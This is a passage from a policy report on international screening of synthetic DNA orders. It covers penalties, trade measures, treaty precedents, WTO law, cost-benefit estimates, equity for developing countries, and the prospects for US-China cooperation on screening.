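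The comparison with car theft is imperfect, however, because professional thieves steal many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas an attacker may need only one successful purchase. Deterrence also fails if the buyer can tell which suppliers screen. Even a supplier that does screen may do it badly enough for an attacker to succeed. In the MIT test, 36 companies shipped disguised virus fragments, including 12 of the 13 tested companies that belonged to the industry's own screening group, according to Zakaria and colleagues.

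A buyer who finds a supplier that doesn't screen orders still needs skill, equipment and time to turn DNA into a working pathogen, and a colleague or biosafety officer may notice. RAND also allows for attacks that fail because the search uses up the attacker's money or a disreputable supplier sends poor material. RAND attributes about half the total risk to accidents. Careless laboratories aren't looking for suppliers that don't screen, so ordinary screening coverage helps much more against accidents than against deliberate attacks.

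### Fines, licenses and public money

Governments can penalize suppliers on their own territory. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins, who expect it to be adopted in 2027. A supplier with revenue of €10 million could be fined up to €500,000. If skipping screening saved that supplier €200,000 a year, the maximum fine would outweigh the saving only if regulators caught it in more than two years out of five.

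Suspending a license is a stronger threat because it stops all the supplier's income. But regulators may hesitate to close a large supplier that thousands of laboratories depend on. They could first bar it from filling orders for sequences of concern, which would hurt its business without interrupting ordinary research. An agreement should require every country to have such penalties, because otherwise suppliers could move to the country with the weakest laws.

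The new American policy, NSTM-6, penalizes buyers instead. It links compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. According to NTI, violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The Act allows private whistleblowers to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Courts can award three times the government's loss.

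These penalties give a university a strong reason to block unapproved suppliers in its purchasing system, but also give a laboratory that has made an honest mistake an equally clear incentive to keep quiet about it. A country that copies the American approach should reduce the penalty for people who report their own errors.

### Selling into large markets

A government can pressure foreign suppliers by setting conditions for selling to its residents. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could spread screening this way without a treaty. A foreign supplier would probably want one certificate that several countries accepted, which would give it a reason to follow the ISO standard. Trade agreements could then require countries to recognize one another's certificates. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, a larger share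 than the United States buys.

There is some evidence for this. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. RAND describes a similar effect for Europe, where the benefits to the EU would rise by about 50% if suppliers that had to screen EU orders screened all their other orders too. RAND presents this as a plausible scenario rather than a forecast, because companies might relocate or comply only in part.

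The White House issued NSTM-6 after Mehta and Hopkins wrote. It applies only to federally funded buyers, so it uses much less than the full buying power of the American market. Even a law covering every American buyer would let a supplier screen only its American orders. AEI reported in January that only one Chinese company had declared compliance with the American framework then in place, although researchers said that more and more low-cost bulk orders were going to China.

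American rules have the least effect on suppliers with no American customers, and a buyer trying to evade the rules would go to those suppliers first. Covering half of the orders would therefore cover less than half of the risk. Mehta and Hopkins also suggest that market access reduces the need for diplomacy over suspicious orders, but a supplier in Brazil still wouldn't know that one in Korea had refused the same buyer. Market access is probably the quickest way to influence the large exporters, but reaching the other suppliers will take action by their own governments.

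### Import and export bans

An agreement could require laboratories in member countries to buy synthetic DNA only from verified suppliers. Inspectors could enforce this much more easily by checking the purchasing records of universities and companies than by relying on border checks, because customs officers can't tell what sequence a tube of DNA contains. Suppliers that don't screen orders would lose their honest customers in member countries, which might persuade them to start screening, but the rule wouldn't stop a determined buyer from receiving a parcel.

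Member countries could also stop exporting synthesizers, and the chemicals they use, to suppliers that refuse to screen. This could put real pressure on a company that depends on imported equipment. But it would also encourage other countries to make their own equipment, so governments should save it for companies that have repeatedly failed tests or refused audits.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how trade rules can draw countries into a treaty. Its parties had to stop importing the main listed chemicals from non-parties in 1990. In 1993 they also banned exports to non-parties and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They decided it wasn't practical to ban goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned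 with solvents.

A country outside the protocol therefore risked losing both customers and supplies. South Korea, which made some of the chemicals and exported products that used them, joined in 1992, and the trade limits appear to have been an important reason. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply. They also had a financial reason to join, because richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund to help cover the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

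The parties have eliminated almost 99% of the listed chemicals. It is unclear how much the trade limits contributed, because the fund and affordable substitutes arrived at around the same time. Some companies also cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect and trace the emissions because the gas shows up in air samples, but unscreened DNA leaves no such trace.

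Each ton of CFCs adds a little more damage, so the Montreal Protocol would have prevented most of the harm even if it had covered only 95% of production. A DNA agreement with the same coverage could still fail, because an attacker could buy from the remaining 5% of suppliers. The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Repeating that delay in a DNA agreement would be a mistake, because attackers could order from those countries in the meantime. Poorer countries would need more funding than they received under the protocol so that they could comply sooner.

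The protocol also lets its parties exempt a non-party that can show it meets the same controls. A similar rule for DNA would let careful suppliers keep exporting even if their governments hadn't joined, including suppliers in places such as Taiwan that can't join most treaties. As with the decision about solvent-cleaned electronics, a DNA agreement shouldn't try to ban medicines or crops whose developers once used unscreened DNA, since nobody could tell by inspecting the product.

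### The limits on chemical transfers

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different trade rules for three lists, or schedules, of chemicals:

- Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and a few toxins. Countries may transfer these only to other parties, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Since April 2000, parties may neither sell them to non-parties nor buy them from non-parties, apart from exceptions for weak mixtures and consumer goods.
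- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts. A party may sell them to a non-party if the buyer's government certifies who will use them and for what, and promises that nobody will pass them on.

The prospect of these limits helped bring in the United States. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect in April 1997. The convention now has 193 parties, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside for reasons largely unrelated to the chemical trade. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force. Trade limits seem to persuade countries that have something to sell, but to have much less effect on governments that think their security is at stake.

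The convention also shows how strict rules can interfere with medicine. Its parties must give 30 days' notice before moving any Schedule 1 chemical between countries. These chemicals include saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts to test whether seafood is safe to eat. The notice period delayed those tests, so in 1999 the parties changed the rule to allow shipments of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical and diagnostic purposes without the wait.

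Drafters could adapt the three schedules to DNA. Long sequences from the most dangerous viruses could go only to parties with a working screening law. Other sequences of concern could go to non-parties with a certificate from the customer's government, and everything else could move freely. The agreement would need an exception for outbreaks from the start, because a country with a new epidemic may need viral genes within days to make diagnostic tests.

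These export limits would protect against dangerous buyers in non-party countries but would do little about careless suppliers there, who are the larger problem. Schedule 2 is a more useful model for dealing with those suppliers because it restricts both imports and exports.

### Peer reviews and public lists

Governments have also changed one another's laws without a treaty. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations through the FATF or one of nine regional bodies. The recommendations include requiring banks to check their customers and report suspicious transactions, duties that closely resemble those involved in DNA screening.

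Experts from other countries assess whether each government's laws match the recommendations and whether those laws work in practice. A government that does badly gets time to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may add it to a public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", which has included North Korea and Iran for years and Myanmar since 2022. The FATF asks its members to make their banks scrutinize business with black-listed countries much more closely, and it calls for further restrictions on the most serious of them.

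The lists work largely because banks and investors react to them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income. Pakistan entered the grey list in 2018. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group, of financing terrorism, after he had largely avoided prison for years. The FATF removed Pakistan from the list in 2022.

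Countries have improved their rules more than how they apply them. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still applied them poorly. Some banks also stopped serving charities and money-transfer firms in poor countries because that was simpler than checking them. DNA suppliers could likewise refuse to serve laboratories in a listed country. The FATF has treated countries unequally, too. In 2016, reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list.

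Peer review would suit DNA screening well, since it covers countries that haven't joined a treaty and tests both law and practice. Publishing a list of countries with weak screening is more doubtful, because it could direct an attacker to a supplier. Money launderers can also read the Financial Action Task Force's grey list of countries with weak controls, but one more illegal transfer does limited damage. Reviewers should instead give a failing government a confidential report and a deadline, and name it publicly only when other countries are ready to restrict trade with it. Even then, they should publish the country's legal failings and keep the results for individual suppliers private.

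### Whether trade law would allow it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban imports or treat one member's goods worse than another's. A ban on synthetic DNA from countries that hadn't joined the agreement would break these rules unless an exception applied. The most promising exception allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly between countries in the same position.

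A dispute about shrimp shows how that might work. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that didn't require fishing boats to fit their nets with escape devices for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled against how the United States applied it, partly because the United States insisted on nearly the same rules as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States then made a real effort to negotiate and agreed to accept programs that worked about as well as its own, and it won the follow-up case in 2001.

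A restriction on DNA would be easiest to defend if it followed that example. Importing countries should judge whether a supplier screens well, whatever its nationality or method, and should first offer to negotiate with everyone. A ban on all suppliers in non-party countries, including those that screen carefully, would be much harder to justify. Following the ISO standard would also help, because WTO rules on technical regulations favor those based on international standards. Mehta and Hopkins suggest notifying the WTO of American screening requirements under those rules, so that other countries can comment.

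Governments could also defend trade restrictions under the WTO's security exceptions. One covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace. This might include carrying out Resolution 1540, but the resolution is too vague to settle the matter. Another covers action to protect a country's essential security interests in an international emergency. In 2019, a WTO panel decided in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may examine whether such an emergency exists, but the United States maintains that each country decides this for itself.

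Such measures are probably lawful if governments design them carefully. No country has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade limits in more than 30 years. A government that lost a case over DNA might also be able to block the ruling by appealing it, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked a quorum since December 2019 and can't hear cases. This makes trade law less of an obstacle for large importers, but gives small exporters less protection from unfair rules.

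### What screening costs and what it saves

Penalties are easier to justify if compliance is cheap, and the direct cost of screening an average order is small. RAND assumes that a supplier spends €100 checking the customer behind each flagged order, and its experts expect 0.5% to 4% of orders to be flagged. Spread over all orders, that comes to between €0.50 and €4 each. RAND considers the €100 figure cautious because some companies report spending about $20 per check, and AI-assisted checks cost even less.

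The full cost is larger because a legal duty also brings paperwork, legal advice and delays. RAND estimates the total cost to suppliers and researchers at about 20% of the value of the synthetic DNA market. But DNA usually accounts for less than 1% of a research budget, so research costs would rise by at most 0.2%. If all suppliers had to start screening at the same time, they could pass the cost on to customers, who would barely notice it.

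The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) estimated in December 2025 that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening of orders longer than 50 base pairs. IFP gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. Together, these figures imply costs of roughly £60 million a year and benefits of £210 million. The benefits are the lives, health and economic output that Britain would save if pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents became less likely. Vallance confirmed in a written answer to Parliament (*Genetics*, 2026) that the government had invited CLTR to present the analysis to officials.

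RAND adapted CLTR's model for the EU, so RAND's results don't independently confirm CLTR's. Its average yearly results over ten years are below, with the range that contains 90% of its simulations.

| EU policy | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Range of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | −€40 million to €720 million |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | −€70 million to €3.25 billion |
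| Mandatory screening | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | −€400 million to €14 billion |

RAND estimates that mandatory screening would have a net benefit of €4.6 billion in 2036, though its summary presents this as the benefit every year. Mandatory screening returns about €6 for each €1 spent. Funding conditions return slightly more per euro because they cost much less, but they leave most of the danger in place. Moving from funding conditions to a mandate would cost another €520 million a year and bring another €3.2 billion in benefits.

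Nearly all of this depends on how likely a catastrophe is. RAND assumes a 1% chance in 2027 of an event as harmful as COVID-19, based on a survey of forecasters, and assumes the risk rises as the market grows. If the true chance were below 0.06%, mandatory screening would cost more than it saved. The same would be true if fewer than 20% of orders complied, or if more than 11% of research stopped or left the EU (RAND expects 0.6%). Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, helped fund the study, but RAND published these break-even points, which makes it easier for skeptics to test its conclusion.

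Even a government that thought every serious attacker would find an unscreened supplier could decide that a screening mandate was worth paying for. RAND estimates that in an average year, the benefit from fewer accidents alone would be €1.8 billion, nearly three times the mandate's total cost.

### Free software and practical help

Poorer countries need more than a favorable cost estimate, because they would pay for screening now while the benefits would be uncertain and shared worldwide. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* names the cost of developing tools among the main barriers to adoption. NTI proposed a shared screening tool in 2019, partly to spare new companies the cost of building their own. IBBIS now offers a free tool of this kind, the Common Mechanism, which has made that barrier much lower. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America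 helped develop it, and Zakaria and colleagues say that IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system.

Free screening software solves only part of the problem. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries had clear rules on DNA synthesis. A supplier there could install the software and still have nobody to ask about a difficult match and no authority to report it to. Zakaria and colleagues therefore want to help governments write rules while helping companies screen.

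They also warn against requiring the most advanced practices from the start, because suppliers that can't meet them may give up altogether. A new supplier could begin with basic sequence screening, simple identity checks, records and a named person to handle problems. It could add harder tasks later, such as judging what an unfamiliar sequence does. Pilot projects could show what works locally before a country passes a law. This approach is sensible if each step has a deadline, since a supplier that stayed at the basic level would remain easy to exploit.

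Clear rules could also reduce the burden of screening. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists AEI interviewed said that the biggest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough. Suppliers didn't know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which documents would satisfy a reviewer. If an agreement set a clear minimum, both groups would know what was required. AEI also proposes that governments give screeners a secure list of laboratories already registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that those laboratories can skip repeated checks.

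A similar fund to the Montreal Protocol's could pay for the rest at a tiny fraction of the cost. If 500 small suppliers each needed $20,000 a year for staff time and training, the total would be $10 million a year. The fund should also help countries develop their own expertise. Mehta and Hopkins note that nearly all companies selling screening services are American, and they recommend tax breaks and export credit to help those companies grow. Other governments might reasonably distrust an agreement that required their suppliers to buy an American service.

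### Article X and the fear of exclusion

Many developing countries will see screening as another way for rich countries to decide who may use biotechnology. Their main legal argument is based on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) traces the article to a 1971 draft by the Soviet Union's allies, which non-aligned countries then strengthened. The article gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons something to gain from joining the convention.

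These countries have long complained that they haven't received what the article promised. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that sanctions, especially American ones, keep out medical and biological supplies and therefore violate the article. During the verification talks of the 1990s, some governments wanted to remove all restrictions on transfers between parties, and others wanted an international body to rule on refused transfers. The United States and Britain reply that they give other countries a great deal of help and don't restrict legitimate trade.

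Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Shearer and colleagues found that only 12 countries, the EU and one international partnership had filed reports on their cooperation under Article X. Developing countries also have a historical reason to doubt promises. In 1992, the Australia Group's members offered to review their chemical export controls, with the aim of lifting them for countries that fully complied with the new chemical weapons treaty. The members still coordinate those controls.

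Supporters of screening can answer that it checks individual customers and doesn't exclude whole countries. RAND expects EU suppliers to wrongly refuse at most about 0.11% of orders. But that figure is an average, and these suppliers may refuse a new laboratory in Malawi far more often than a famous university in Munich unless the customer rules accept evidence that the laboratory can provide.

Poorer countries have a reason to comply because they have the most to lose from a pandemic. IFP points out that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of vaccine during COVID-19. Their governments might accept screening more readily if joining the agreement also brought faster access to DNA. For example, a laboratory verified by its own government could receive sequences of concern from any party to the agreement within a fixed number of days, without a separate export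 license for each order. Exporting countries would have to give up some control, which would make the offer more credible than another promise to cooperate.

The agreement should also require suppliers to report how many orders they refuse from each country. If they refused Kenyan laboratories ten times as often as German ones for the same sequences, the parties could investigate and correct the problem. No country should face trade limits for lacking a screening system until the others have offered it money and training and given it perhaps two years to use them.

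## An understanding between the United States and China

Trade limits can pressure a small country that stays out of an agreement, but other governments could hardly use them against the United States or China. These two countries have the most DNA suppliers and produce most of the leading AI models, so an agreement would have a very large gap if either refused to screen.

### Why these two countries matter most

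ChinaTalk says about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are Chinese. IFP similarly found that about a third are Chinese and a quarter American, though the two figures for China may well come from the same data. Both figures are shares of companies, so they don't show how much of the world's synthetic DNA China makes. But researchers told AEI that cheap bulk orders increasingly go to China, so the practices of Chinese suppliers affect laboratories far outside the country.

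The two countries also have different strengths in AI. According to ChinaTalk, the best Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that someone could misuse, but have much weaker safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the American think tank Brookings Institution, that almost all of China's models are open source.

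China is unlikely to give up open models. Its developers release them so that companies at home and abroad will build on them, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict them as a disguised attempt to hold China back. The United States doesn't restrict open models either, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages them. Screening DNA orders is a more promising subject for an agreement, because it wouldn't require either government to change its AI policy.

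### What Chinese law requires

Shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, ChinaTalk reported that China had no national law requiring suppliers to screen their orders. The closest was the Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021. Article 63 requires government departments and military bodies to monitor and investigate the making, acquisition and transfer of organisms, toxins, equipment or technology that could be useful for bioterrorism or biological weapons. They must also take "all necessary preventative and disposal measures". According to ChinaTalk, parts of the law could plausibly be read as calling for screening.

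Article 39 of the same law may be a better starting point. It requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and special biological materials so that the authorities can trace them, and it bars private individuals from buying them. Chinese regulators could add benchtop synthesizers or particular sequences to the list.

However, neither article requires suppliers to compare sequences or check their customers. Article 63 names organisms and toxins, not gene fragments, so officials would have to treat fragments as "technology" or write a new rule. As in Japan, the law is stricter on exports than on domestic sales, so Chinese suppliers have a stronger legal reason to check foreign orders.

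ChinaTalk suggests that China could find customer screening easier than other countries, because it already runs identity checks on most of its population. Those checks would help only in part, because a buyer's real name doesn't show whether they have a good reason to want a pathogen gene, and the Chinese identity system doesn't cover the foreign laboratories that buy from Chinese companies.

Some of the largest suppliers with Chinese links, including GenScript and, since 2017, BGI Bio-Solutions, already screen voluntarily as members of the IGSC. Chinese companies and experts have also worked with IBBIS. But 34% of 200 suppliers is nearly 70 companies, and most of them don't belong to the IGSC.

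American policy also weakens one incentive for Chinese firms to screen. In 2022 the Pentagon put BGI Genomics, part of the same group as BGI Bio-Solutions, on a list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. BGI Genomics denies the link. Some American laboratories will avoid a supplier connected to a listed company however well it screens, so the prospect of American customers gives that supplier little reason to screen.

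### The joint statement on screening

The clearest Chinese support for compulsory screening comes from outside government. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Beijing organization with close ties to the state, has held "Track II" talks with NTI, where Chinese and American experts meet unofficially. The talks produced the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, signed by Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, and Jaime Yassif, an NTI vice president. The statement is undated and doesn't bind either government.

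CACDA and NTI call for mandatory screening of sequences and customers, "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". They also want countries to assess new biological risks together, build technical safeguards for AI used in biology, and let experts from different countries draft standards for overseeing research that could be misused. They say nobody should ever create mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) and ask for national and international rules to guard against it.

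The statement avoids the most difficult subjects. It deals with misuse by non-state actors, so neither country has to discuss the other's possible weapons programs. Each country would write its own screening law, and the statement doesn't ask them to report suspicious orders to each other or to restrict open models.

CACDA is close to the government and probably would not have signed a call for mandatory screening if Beijing strongly opposed it. Its signature is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the ministries that regulate biotechnology are preparing a screening rule.

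### The official talks

Government talks on AI resumed after President Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue.

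The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

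Neither side mentioned biology when discussing the agenda. In October 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics: how to classify AI risks, which incidents the countries must report and how quickly, and how to give China and other countries a proper voice. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

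Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions biology.

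It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month, and there appears to have been no public report of it by early December. Officials may have met quietly or treated the Shenzhen summit as the round. Either way, there is no public sign that they have discussed DNA synthesis. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, although new American limits on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal are straining relations, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports.

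### Contingent and demonstrated cooperation

ChinaTalk argues that screening could make progress even when the two governments don't trust each other. It distinguishes contingent cooperation, in which each country acts only if the other does, from demonstrated cooperation, in which each country does something it wants to do anyway and gives the other evidence that it has done it. Arms control is usually contingent, because a country that gives up missiles while its rival secretly keeps them ends up weaker. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom ChinaTalk quotes, also expects the most important steps on AI safety to be domestic.

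Which kind applies depends on the costs and benefits of screening. Suppose screening its own suppliers costs a country *c* and brings it a benefit *b*, whatever the other country does. It gains a further *s* if the other country screens. When *b* is greater than *c*, screening is worthwhile regardless of what the other country does, and demonstrated cooperation is enough. When *b* is less than *c* but *b* + *s* is greater than *c*, both countries gain if both screen, but each would gain more if only the other screened. They then need a contingent deal, with a way to detect cheating.

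The European estimates suggest that screening belongs in the first group. RAND found that compulsory screening in the EU would be worth about six times its cost even if foreign suppliers didn't follow, partly because it would also reduce accidents at home. The numbers for China could be quite different, and they depend heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. But China has its own reason to act, since Xi would not want another pandemic to begin there.

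Some American companies may still worry that Chinese rivals will gain if only the United States tightens its rules. ChinaTalk argues that ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, so screening can't slow the industry much. This is convincing for drug companies but less so for DNA suppliers, who could lobby hard against a rule their foreign competitors didn't face.

Even in this field, demonstrated cooperation would not be enough to catch a purchase split between an American supplier and a Chinese one. The two governments would have to exchange information about individual customers, and each will be reluctant to share it unless the other does the same. ChinaTalk suggests leaving this problem, along with benchtop synthesizers, until the two countries are used to acting in parallel.

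### A shared baseline, then totals

The first step in ChinaTalk's plan is a fairly minimal baseline. The two governments would agree on which kinds of orders suppliers should screen, the minimum length, which categories of sequence need human review, and what information customers must provide. Each would then put the baseline into its own rules. They could start from the 50-nucleotide minimum in the new American policy, NSTM-6, and suppliers in both countries could use the free IBBIS software.

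Next, each country would report combined figures on its suppliers' screening, including how much of the market those suppliers covered. The two countries wouldn't have to measure everything the same way, as long as each could see that the other had taken real action. ChinaTalk suggests that relatively neutral organizations such as IBBIS and SecureDNA could host technical talks.

These steps would be cheap, and neither government would have to admit the other's inspectors. But totals that a government compiles itself are weak evidence, so demonstrating cooperation requires a check by someone outside the government. A neutral organization could place the same test orders with suppliers in both countries, give each government the results for its own companies, and publish only the national pass rates.

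The United States also has less to show China than ChinaTalk hoped. NSTM-6 applies to laboratories with federal research money, so Washington can't yet show that all American suppliers screen all their customers. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should demand more of their companies than the United States does of its own. A law from Congress requiring such screening would be more persuasive than any assurance from American diplomats.

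### Bargaining for advantage

Some Americans fear that China will use any agreement to slow the United States down, and James Lewis's account of China's tactics in conventional-weapons talks gives them some reason to. China is suspicious of the United States too. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants AI safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

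DNA screening would do little to slow either country's AI, because it doesn't limit chips or models and DNA suppliers bear nearly all of the cost. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and a screening rule wouldn't threaten that lead.

A more realistic danger is that China would offer screening in exchange for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs or better chips. AI and trade are easy to link because the first AI session took place within the trade talks and Bessent speaks for the United States on both. Beijing also has a new grievance to raise, because the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

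The two countries have made a bargain of this kind before. In late 2025 the United States halved a tariff on Chinese goods in return for Chinese action against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The cooperation has had some results. In September the United States welcomed new Chinese export controls on two more of these chemicals, and both governments reported recent arrests, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But China could withdraw its help if the tariff went back up. American negotiators should therefore not offer concessions in return for DNA screening, even if that means a slower start.

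### Admitting failures

The second objection is that neither government will admit when its screening fails. ChinaTalk concedes that China tends to conceal biosecurity mistakes, and the United States has kept biodefense projects secret too. ChinaTalk would therefore begin with totals.

Totals can't reveal the worst failures, however. If a supplier's software misses a dangerous sequence, the company records an ordinary sale, and the national figures look as good as before. A fall in the number of flagged orders could mean that fewer people are trying to buy dangerous material or that the software has stopped recognizing it. Test orders would help distinguish the two explanations, but only if the governments let someone see the results.

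The new incident channel could carry urgent warnings, but so far officials have described it only as a way to report problems with AI models. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for reporting, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An unexplained shipment of viral DNA could cause the same confusion. The governments could add one narrow category to the channel, for cases in which a supplier has already sent a highly dangerous sequence abroad and can't confirm who received it. Giving the warning would be in the sending country's own interest, because it would look far worse if the other country found the package first.

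This would still depend on a government being willing to embarrass itself, and it would probably miss many cases. But the fentanyl arrests suggest that the two countries can work together on individual suspects when both want the same result.

### The suppliers neither country controls

The United States and China can't block purchases of dangerous DNA by themselves, because a buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. By IFP's and ChinaTalk's figures, about 118 of the world's 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are American or Chinese. If all of them screened perfectly and nobody else did, a buyer who picked suppliers at random would have about a 41% chance of reaching one that didn't screen on the first attempt and a 93% chance within five. If the EU's 22 or so suppliers also screened perfectly, the chances would still be 30% and 84%.

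These figures are too pessimistic, because some suppliers in other countries already screen orders and a refused buyer might be caught before trying again. They also leave out the foreign customers of American and Chinese companies, whose orders would go through the same checks. Still, until other governments joined, a two-country understanding would mostly help against accidents and careless buyers.

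If China also required screening, developing countries could find it harder to dismiss it as a Western restriction, though they might resent a standard that the United States and China had written without them. The baseline should therefore follow the existing ISO standard where it can, and any other country should be free to adopt the baseline and report its own totals.

### The case for a modest technical exchange

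MacCarthy and Schonander expect even less of the talks. They want government experts to meet regularly and share what they know about testing AI models and reducing misuse. Their short list of subjects includes cyberattacks, unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, and AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Neither country would give anything up in return for action by the other. The talks would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of open release.

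Their main argument is that the two governments lack the trust for anything more. They cite Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who hopes for agreed red lines on subjects including biosecurity. They reply that such limits might come later, once the experts have built up some confidence. In the meantime, the leaders could announce policies that each already holds. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they had to negotiate only when and where to say so.

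The choice of delegates matters too. When the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Trade negotiators alone are unlikely to make much progress on DNA, so a session on it would need people who test screening software or write biotechnology rules, such as NIST's specialists and their Chinese counterparts.

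The United States and China appear to have common ground for such a session. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) discusses the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks, drawing on Edelman's seven years in unofficial talks between them. A technical exchange would also be more likely than a formal agreement to survive the next dispute over chips or Taiwan.

The weakness of the Brookings proposal is that experts could meet for years without any supplier changing its practices. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks shouldn't aim at shared norms, which would exclude even ChinaTalk's modest baseline. Their caution makes sense for AI models, because nobody has yet agreed how to test them. It is less persuasive for DNA screening, where written standards already exist and GenScript and BGI have followed one for years. The experts could first meet to compare how each country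 tests its screening software, and then ask each government to publish the minimum it requires of its suppliers.

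## Choosing the forum and the legal form

Even if the United States and China published matching rules for their suppliers, other governments would need a forum to adopt and revise them. They could use an existing treaty, create a new one, or leave much of the work to industry. The choice affects how many countries take part, how soon the rules take effect, whether anyone can enforce them, and how easily experts can update them as the science changes.

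### Seven routes compared

| Route | Who takes part | Time to agree | Legal force | Updating technical rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Countries that choose to join | Usually years, plus ratification | Binding on members | Easy only if the treaty includes a simplified procedure |
| Protocol to the BWC | BWC members that ratify it | Long; the last attempt began in 1994 and failed in 2001 | Binding on those that ratify | As for a new treaty |
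| BWC review-conference understanding | All BWC members, by consensus | Possible in 2027, otherwise around 2032 | Not binding by itself, but guides how members read the treaty | About every five years |
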